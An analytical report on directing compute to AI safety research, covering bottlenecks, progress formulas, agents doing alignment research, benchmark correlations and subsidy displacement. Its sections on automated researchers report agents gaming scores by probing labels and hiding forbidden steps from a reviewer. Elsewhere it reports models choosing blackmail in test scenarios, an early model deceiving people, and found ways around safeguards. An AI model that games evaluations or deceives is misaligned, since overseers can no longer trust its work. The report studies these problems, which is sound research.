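Gan assumes that a larger share of compute speeds up safety research, while Fudenberg and Koh treat its pace as fixed. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether researchers mainly lack compute or something else, such as people, ideas, data or access to models. The main shortage varies by type of research and is changing as AI agents take over some of the work.

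### Needs by type of research

The table gives a cost for each type of work. Where the original figure was in chips, the cost is based on November's price of $2.95 per H100-hour. The AI Cyber Challenge and Sarvam AI's commercial model are stand-ins from outside safety research, but a safety team would face similar costs for work of the same size.

| Research | Example and compute cost | What else it needs |
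|---|---|---|
| Theory | Economists studying incentives for AI systems: almost nothing beyond salaries | People with good ideas |
| Interpretability of open models | Keeping Llama 3.1 405B running on 11 chips: $780 a day | Developers who publish their models |
| Evaluations of agents | The AI Cyber Challenge final: $51,000 per team | Access to the model, and tests that measure the right thing |
| Retraining an open model | Removing a Llama 2 model's refusals: a few hundred dollars | Suitable training data |
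| Training a large model from scratch | Sarvam AI's 18 million GPU-hours: $53 million | Experienced engineers |
| AI agents doing research | Nine agents working for five days: $18,000 | A measure of success that agents can't easily cheat |

A $50,000 compute grant would pay for two months of continuous work on one of the largest open models, a single round of agent tests, or a thousandth of a large training run. It would do almost nothing for a theorist. Safety experiments that developers run on their own largest models are the most expensive part of the field, and their costs are the hardest to estimate because developers rarely publish them.

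### What researchers say they lack

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed American AI researchers. It did so mostly in June, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It contacted people who had published in 20 leading journals and conferences, along with technical staff in industry. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics.

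Respondents gave talent higher priority than compute. Ninety per cent rated talent or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43 per cent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

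These answers may understate the shortage, because researchers tend to plan projects that fit the compute they have. Someone who never considered training a large model would not report having rejected the idea. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry, but more often said their needs had grown faster than their access. CSET also found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it. A safety researcher who runs agents on long tasks today is probably more like those heavy users than like the typical 2022 respondent.

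Later evidence is more specific to safety but weaker. Prolific asked AI practitioners about their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Thirty per cent chose limits on human feedback, 24 per cent evaluation, 22 per cent gaps in theory, and 15 per cent compute and other resources. Prolific sells human feedback, so it has an interest in the first answer.

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Many talented juniors want to enter the field, but even organisations with the money to hire them can't absorb them. MATS presents these as impressions from interviews, and it too has an interest in the subject. Its recommendations include giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, so they learn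 the engineering skills developers need. Using compute this way would ease the shortage of people, though slowly.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write that human researchers are the bottleneck, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. CAIS, however, says that many researchers outside industry cannot pursue advanced safety research because they lack compute. Both can be right, since a team with access to a million chips can run out of people first, while a professor with eight chips runs out of compute first. Teams inside frontier developers can also be short of compute, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was when its managers refused its requests for chips.

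### Borrowing a formula from capability research

The formula that Greenblatt proposed, and that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, gives a rough idea of how much faster safety research would go with more compute and the same staff:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Greenblatt 's formula was meant for software progress in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, so applying it to safety research is an assumption. The formula probably suits training experiments better than theory, where the compute exponent should be close to zero.

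The exponents measure how strongly progress responds to each input. One per cent more compute speeds up research by about 0.45 per cent. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. "Labour" here means how fast the existing staff work. According to Redwood Research, doubling the number of staff would help much less than doubling everyone's speed.

Suppose a developer raises safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 25 per cent and keeps the same safety staff. In the earlier estimate of 600,000 H100e for research, safety compute would rise from 36,000 to 150,000 H100e. The rate of safety progress is then multiplied by

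(25 ÷ 6)^0.45 ≈ 1.9.

The capability share falls from 94 to 75 per cent, so the rate of capability progress is multiplied by

(75 ÷ 94)^0.45 ≈ 0.90,

a slowdown of about 10 per cent. The effects differ so much because the same 19 percentage points quadruple a small allocation but take only a fifth of a large one. This leaves out spillover from the safety research to capabilities.

Returns diminish as safety research's share of compute grows. Raising the share from 6 to 7 per cent speeds up the research by 7 per cent, while raising it from 24 to 25 per cent adds only 2 per cent. Going from 6 to 25 per cent gives a 1.9-fold gain, and staff would have to work 3.2 times as fast to match that without extra compute.

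### If labour and compute cannot replace each other

In Greenblatt's formula, more chips can partly make up for a shortage of people. A researcher can run 50 versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to try. But someone still has to design the experiments and interpret the results, and Tadepalli points out that compute without researchers "has nothing worth running".

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A more general formula is

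progress = (0.55 × *L*^ρ + 0.45 × *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where *L* and *C* are labour and compute relative to their current levels. As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. The table applies both formulas to the move from 6 to 25 per cent, and includes the other exponents that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible.

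| Assumption | Rate of safety progress | Slowdown in capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, compute exponent 0.45 | 1.9 times | 10 per cent |
| Compute exponent 0.3 | 1.5 times | 7 per cent |
| Compute exponent 0.7 | 2.7 times | 15 per cent |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.5 times | 10 per cent |
| σ = 0.2 | 1.2 times | 12 per cent |
| Fixed proportions | No change | 20 per cent |

With fixed proportions, the extra chips do nothing for safety because the staff already have all the compute they can use. The policy's only effect would be to slow capability research by taking chips from it. The last three rows also assume that safety teams start with a sensible balance of people and chips. Even with fixed proportions, a team with half the compute its staff could use would double its output as it received the missing half, then gain nothing from any more chips.

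The best recent evidence about σ comes from capability research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. The general formula supports this, because if σ were 0.2, no amount of labour could speed research up by more than 22 per cent. At 0.5, doubling the speed would take 11 times the labour.

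Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling the speed of research takes only 3.5 times the labour. METR (2026) had given the same figure in a July note, as a guess at how much more productive researchers would have to become before Anthropic's overall research went twice as fast. The figures match so closely that METR may have used similar exponents, which makes their agreement weak support for the formula.

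Tadepalli's objection to METR's estimate also weakens Davidson's argument. If Anthropic gave its more productive researchers more compute, labour alone did not double the speed, and a lower σ would also fit the evidence. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson also thinks compute may become a bottleneck as labour grows further.

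For safety research, it seems reasonable to expect a gain of between 1.2 and 1.9 times from quadrupling compute with the same people. The low end applies to teams that already have enough chips, and the high end to teams that can easily turn compute into more experiments.

### Agents that do alignment research

These estimates hold labour fixed, but a developer can now use compute to run AI agents that do part of a researcher's job. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training data, often wrongly, and the researcher has to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performs as well as it would with correct labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

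The score is the fraction of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(trained model − weak model) ÷ (model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. The models studied had only half a billion and 4 billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours.

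The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

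When Wen and colleagues let the agents choose their own directions, most soon converged on a few approaches, so adding agents did not automatically add ideas. Giving each agent a different starting direction prevented this and led to better results. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise, but the team suspects it adapted the method poorly.

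In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on ten problems that include deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, each of which got about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program rejected methods that made the model less capable.

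The best methods closed between 26 per cent (flattery) and 96 per cent (exploiting flawed goals) of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. They also improved results on a test that the agents had not been trying to pass, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not.

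The compute was cheap. The agents proposed about 1,660 methods across the ten problems, which comes to around 830 GPU-hours of training, or $2,400 at November's H100 price. An H200 costs somewhat more. Running the 50 agents for up to 48 hours each, at roughly $4 an hour, added at most $9,600. For this kind of work, outside researchers may need credits for a capable model more than they need a cluster.

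Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded 2.4 per cent after detecting cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since the monitors were also AI models.

Another experiment suggests that such work can transfer to large models. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained model's alignment scores came close to those of the released model. The comparison covers only the same ten problems, so it does not show that the agent's version was as safe overall.

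### How agents turn compute into labour

A developer that uses some of its extra chips to run agents increases both labour and compute, the two inputs in Greenblatt's formula. If each rose 4.2-fold, as safety's share does in the worked example, safety research would go 4.2 times as fast instead of 1.9 times. That is an upper limit, because adding agents in parallel helps less than making each researcher faster. A need to combine labour and experiments in fixed proportions would also matter less, since the developer could increase both together.

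Each agent in Wen's study cost $22 per hour, including its experiments, which is as much as renting 7.5 H100s. At that rate, the extra 114,000 H100e in the worked example could support about 15,000 such agents running continuously. In the study, nine agents needed separate research directions to avoid duplicating each other's work, and nobody has a list of 15,000 good directions.

Both studies also chose problems whose solutions a program can score. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can raise their scores without cheating. Many of the hardest safety problems can't be scored by a program. Researchers who want to know whether a model is hiding its aims, for example, may have no correct answers to check an agent's work against, so its mistakes could go unnoticed.

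People would then have to check more of the work. If a researcher needed just one hour a week to review each agent's output, 15,000 agents would require 375 full-time reviewers with the experience that MATS's interviewees found scarce. Agents can do some of the checking, as they did in Chen's study, but a developer that relies on them has to trust models of the kind it is trying to make safe.

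## Whether steering compute advances safety faster than capabilities

Raising safety's share of a developer's research compute from 6 to 25 per cent would speed up safety research, perhaps by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. This helps only if capabilities speed up less. Steering compute toward safety might not help, because safety research may improve capabilities as a side effect, a recipient may use donated chips to free its own for other work, or outside funders may have too little compute to make any difference.

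### Benchmarks that rise with capability

If most safety research is really capability research under another name, moving compute between the two changes little. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, and used it as a single capability score. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed.

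| Benchmark (a higher score is always safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
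| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied rose strongly with model capability. Ordinary capability tests have an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA are capability tests too. A developer could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise, and advertise this as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing.

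These correlations are only indirect evidence of spillover, because they show that more capable models get better safety scores, whereas the objection is that safety research makes models more capable. But a team that uses its compute to raise a score that larger models will raise anyway is probably doing capability research or work that will soon be redundant. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises safety researchers to choose problems that scale does not solve and leave the rest to capability researchers. It adds that little compute may be available for safety during an intelligence explosion, so using it to make models smarter would be a mistake.

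A commenter on that post objected that the correlations describe past models. Newer models have usually had more safety training as well as more compute, which could produce a correlation by itself, and WMDP's negative correlation could reverse if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models. adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and recommended recalculating them as training methods change.

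Later studies support the general finding but suggest that single correlations are less reliable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, but tests of refusing harmful requests, and of not refusing harmless ones, measured something separate. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently, and a benchmark's scoring method predicted its results better than the concept it was supposed to measure did.

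Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, including one that asks a model whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, and it fell to 0.16 when they expanded the sample to 20, which is not much smaller than Ren and colleagues' sample of 26.

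A benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability without being a good safety test. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data and finds that most of the low-correlation benchmarks are unrelated to one another, except for three jailbreak tests. A funder could ask applicants to report how their measure of success varies with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, but would still need experts to judge whether that measure captures anything important.

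Some safety problems get worse as models improve. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with more knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes similar early signs from several other benchmarks. Capability research won't solve these problems as a by-product, so safety compute is better used on them than on raising truthfulness scores.

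### Training on human feedback

The most disputed case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which set off a race among technology companies. Christiano defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and the comments on the post contain much of the case against it.

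One critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and attributed most of its success to human feedback. Christiano replied that the convenient chat format and easy public access mattered more than human feedback, and that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He also thought that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used human feedback or something equally good even without Christiano's earlier work.

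The two sides had little evidence to settle this. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a successor trained with reinforcement learning, and Christiano considered the improvement modest. But the successor may also have had different training data. The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a product without RLHF, but relied on another forum user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

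They eventually came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. If total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, an extra $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was willing to accept. He estimated that AI would have been slowed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped it up by perhaps a few days. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. These estimates use different milestones, but one piece of safety research may have sped up AI by about as much as a well-publicised voluntary delay would slow it.

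Christiano thinks developing RLHF was worth it because researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study how it fails, for example when a model learns to mislead the people rating it. Another commenter objected that if someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, both the safety benefit and the harm would have occurred without this work. Christiano answered that doing something earlier, and in a different way, still matters. That is true, but the same reasoning applies to the acceleration of capabilities.

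RLHF also left serious problems. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists sycophancy among them, along with an incentive to say what people find convincing instead of what is true. But the sycophancy may not come mainly from RLHF, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same relationship between capability and sycophancy in base models, which have not been trained on human feedback.

Christiano himself says that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research. He favours work on questions where people can't easily judge the answer, and on cases where a model seems to have information that is missing from its answers to users. A funder could therefore support research on RLHF's failures and leave ordinary improvements to companies, which already have a commercial reason to pay for them.

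### Interpretability

Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the dispute about it depends on examples. In 2022, interpretability researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later that year, researchers mostly from Stanford used a test of the same ability to help design H3, a type of model meant to process long texts with less computation. Some of Nvidia's open models use later designs from the same family.

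The H3 example shows that interpretability can help capability researchers, though H3's designers might have thought of a similar test themselves. Defenders of interpretability add that developers have made most of their progress through larger training runs, better data and trial and error, without understanding their models' inner workings. The spillover into capabilities has probably been small so far, but it could grow if interpretability succeeds, since a researcher who can explain why a model makes mistakes is well placed to correct them.

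In a 2023 LessWrong essay, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a compromise in which researchers would first show a few trusted people any findings that could greatly help capabilities, and publish the rest widely. Unless auditors can grant exceptions quickly, this conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to make developers publish the results of research done with their safety compute.

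### Moving chips or adding them

Even large spillovers don't cancel the benefit of moving compute out of capability research. Suppose, pessimistically, that every two chips used for safety research also do the work of one chip in capability research. A developer with 94 units of capability compute and 6 of safety compute then has the equivalent of 94 + 3 = 97 units for capabilities. If it moves 19 units to safety, it has 75 + 12.5 = 87.5. With the exponent of 0.45 from Greenblatt's formula, the rate of capability progress is multiplied by

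(87.5 ÷ 97)^0.45 ≈ 0.95.

Capability progress slows by about 5 per cent, instead of the 10 per cent expected without spillover.

If a government or donor supplies the 19 units as new chips, capability research keeps all 94 of its own and gains the spillover, for a total of 94 + 12.5 = 106.5. The rate is then multiplied by

(106.5 ÷ 97)^0.45 ≈ 1.04,

so capability progress speeds up by about 4 per cent. With the exponent of one half that Gan uses, both changes are about 5 per cent.

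| Share of safety compute that also acts as capability compute | 19 units moved from capability research | 19 units of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent slower | No change |
| Half | 5 per cent slower | 4 per cent faster |
| All | No change | 8 per cent faster |

In the middle row, safety research is up to 1.9 times as fast however the developer gets the compute. So new chips still advance safety more than capabilities, as long as safety research speeds up by more than 4 per cent. But new chips also leave less time for everything compute can't accelerate, such as passing laws or negotiating a treaty, because a year's capability progress would take about 50 weeks.

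The same calculation gives a tiny speedup for grants to outsiders. At November's price, NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers would pay to run about 1,930 H100e. If half of that acted as capability compute for a developer the size of Anthropic at the end of 2025, it would speed up capability research by less than 0.1 per cent, or about six and a half hours of progress a year.

That result could be badly wrong for an individual project, because the formula assumes that spillover is proportional to compute. The early RLHF experiments used very little compute by today's standards, yet every major developer adopted the method. A funder giving new chips to outsiders should therefore worry more about whether a project might produce a general way to improve models that needs little compute than about how many chips it gives.

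General compute subsidies are riskier than grants for safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competing developers who divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes them safer only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that an equal increase in spending on both raises safety relative to performance. A government that only lowers chip prices is relying on that condition, which nobody has shown to hold.

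### Displacement

A developer that receives chips for safety research can move its existing safety jobs onto them and use its own chips for something else, without relabelling any project. If Anthropic had received 10,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and responded this way, its safety researchers would still have had about 36,000 H100e. Its capability researchers would have had 574,000 instead of 564,000, enough to work about 0.8 per cent faster. The donor would have paid for capability research, even though every donated chip was running safety experiments.

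Governments have faced the same problem with research subsidies for decades, and the evidence is mixed. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the studies in 2000 and found that public money replaced private research spending in about a third of them. In the same year, Scott Wallsten found that grants from an American programme for small businesses displaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. But Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, using changes in defence spending, found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to 5 or 6 per cent more privately funded research.

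Saul Lach's 2002 study of Israeli manufacturers is probably the most useful comparison for compute. Subsidies led small firms to spend much more of their own money on research, but had no clear effect on large firms, which received most of the money. A large firm has more projects it would have paid for anyway. Frontier developers resemble the large firms, while subsidized compute given to a university group with eight chips can displace the use of at most those eight.

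Displacement is also less harmful when the savings stay in safety research. If the AI Security Institute replaced cloud credits with donated chips and spent the savings on salaries, alignment research would lose nothing and might benefit, since many of the institute's applicants probably need staff more than compute. The funder should ask whether there are savings and where they go.

US federal law requires school districts to use certain federal grants to supplement state and local money, not to replace it. A compute donor could adapt this rule to detect whether its gift is replacing compute that a developer would have used for safety anyway. The donor could require the developer to report what share of its own compute went to safety in the year before the gift, and to maintain that share. The baseline has to be a share because a fixed number of chips, like the one in OpenAI's pledge, soon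 becomes a small part of a growing fleet.

One week's figure is not enough to set a baseline, and Anthropic expects its published numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. The outside evaluators it plans to admit could keep a longer record and list donated chips separately from the company's own.

For grants to researchers, a lottery would give better evidence. Britain's open access call already allows one among proposals of similar quality when there isn't enough compute. A year later, UKRI could ask winners and losers how many GPU-hours they used from all sources, and for what. The awards led to more safety research if the losers dropped or shrank their experiments, but mostly displaced other compute if the losers ran nearly the same safety experiments on other machines.

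### Tiny grants and large fleets

A well-designed grant may still be too small to matter. Even NVIDIA's pledge is only about a thousandth of OpenAI's chip fleet at the end of 2025, so it might be better to work on changing how developers use their own chips.

The main reply is that findings are easier to share than compute. A university group can develop a method on a few chips, and a developer can then apply it to its largest model. In 2023 Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train models on people's preferences, after testing it on models with at most about 6 billion parameters. The following year Meta used it to train Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. This is clear evidence that small-scale work can change a frontier developer's practice. But the method makes models more useful as well as better behaved, so it is also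 an example of spillover into capabilities.

Security testing gives examples with less spillover into capabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American government's testing centre had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that, combined, let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said that Britain's AISI had submitted more than a dozen reports of ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led it to change its systems.

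Outsiders' influence is harder to establish when a developer was already working on the problem. Earlier in 2025 the British evaluator Apollo Research had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic released a later version and said further training had largely fixed the problem, but it might have done that training without Apollo's advice.

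Alignment methods developed on small models also don't always transfer to large ones, and the one that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no clear difference. Outside researchers would have more influence if developers agreed to test the researchers' most promising results on a large model.

Independent evaluation can be useful even at a small scale, because its value depends partly on who does it. Wang and colleagues, five researchers without institutional affiliations, showed that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main measure of one agent-safety benchmark, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A developer with a good score has little reason to look for that flaw. Desai and colleagues' much larger study took about 1,050 GPU-hours, which would cost around $3,100 at November's H100 price. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied that much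 compute in about two seconds.

Evaluators still need access to closed models. Tests that use little compute will also miss some problems, since an agent that behaves well for an hour may not over a week.

Funders can also buy compute that frontier developers don't use. Epoch AI thinks this was probably more than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A thousandth of the world's total was about 16,000 H100e, eight times what NVIDIA's pledge would supply. Renting that much at November's price would cost around $410 million a year, which a government could afford and which is roughly 1 per cent of You's annualised figure for Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. Because the leading developers' share is growing, long-term contracts signed now would be worth more than a promise to buy later.

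### When allocation favours safety

The conditions depend on what the allocator wants to achieve. A modest aim is for safety to advance proportionally faster than capabilities. Let *S* be a developer's safety compute and *C* its capability compute, including spillover. Suppose a donor adds a small amount, the developer displaces a fraction *d* of it into capability research, and a fraction *p* of the compute that stays in safety also acts as capability compute. If both kinds of research respond to compute in the same way, safety gains ground when

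*C* ÷ *S* > *p* + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*).

In the example, *C* ÷ *S* is 97 ÷ 6, or about 16. With *p* at one half, the condition holds until the developer displaces 94 per cent of the gift. The limit is this high because safety starts with so little compute that even a small net addition is a large proportional increase. If safety research responded only half as strongly to compute as capability research does, the limit would still be 88 per cent. If safety teams couldn't use more chips at all, no amount of displacement would be acceptable.

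A stricter aim is to advance safety without bringing dangerous capabilities closer. Adding chips doesn't achieve this when there is spillover or displacement, unless the developer also gives up capability compute. The most reliable approach is to take the chips from capability research or to limit that research directly. Under the minimum shares for customers and safety that the AI Futures Project eventually wants, only 5 of every 100 chips a developer added could go to capability research, which would limit displacement. Such limits have some support inside the industry. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research.

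Outside grants of compute favour safety over capabilities when the recipients would otherwise go without the compute, better models won't solve the problem being studied, and somebody can act on the result. The project should also be unlikely to produce a general improvement in training, or its funder should agree in advance on who will see the findings. A university group that has eight chips and studies how agents evade monitoring could meet all these conditions. A frontier developer that wants donated chips to make its chatbot follow instructions better would probably have paid for the work itself, and its competitors would want to copy the results.
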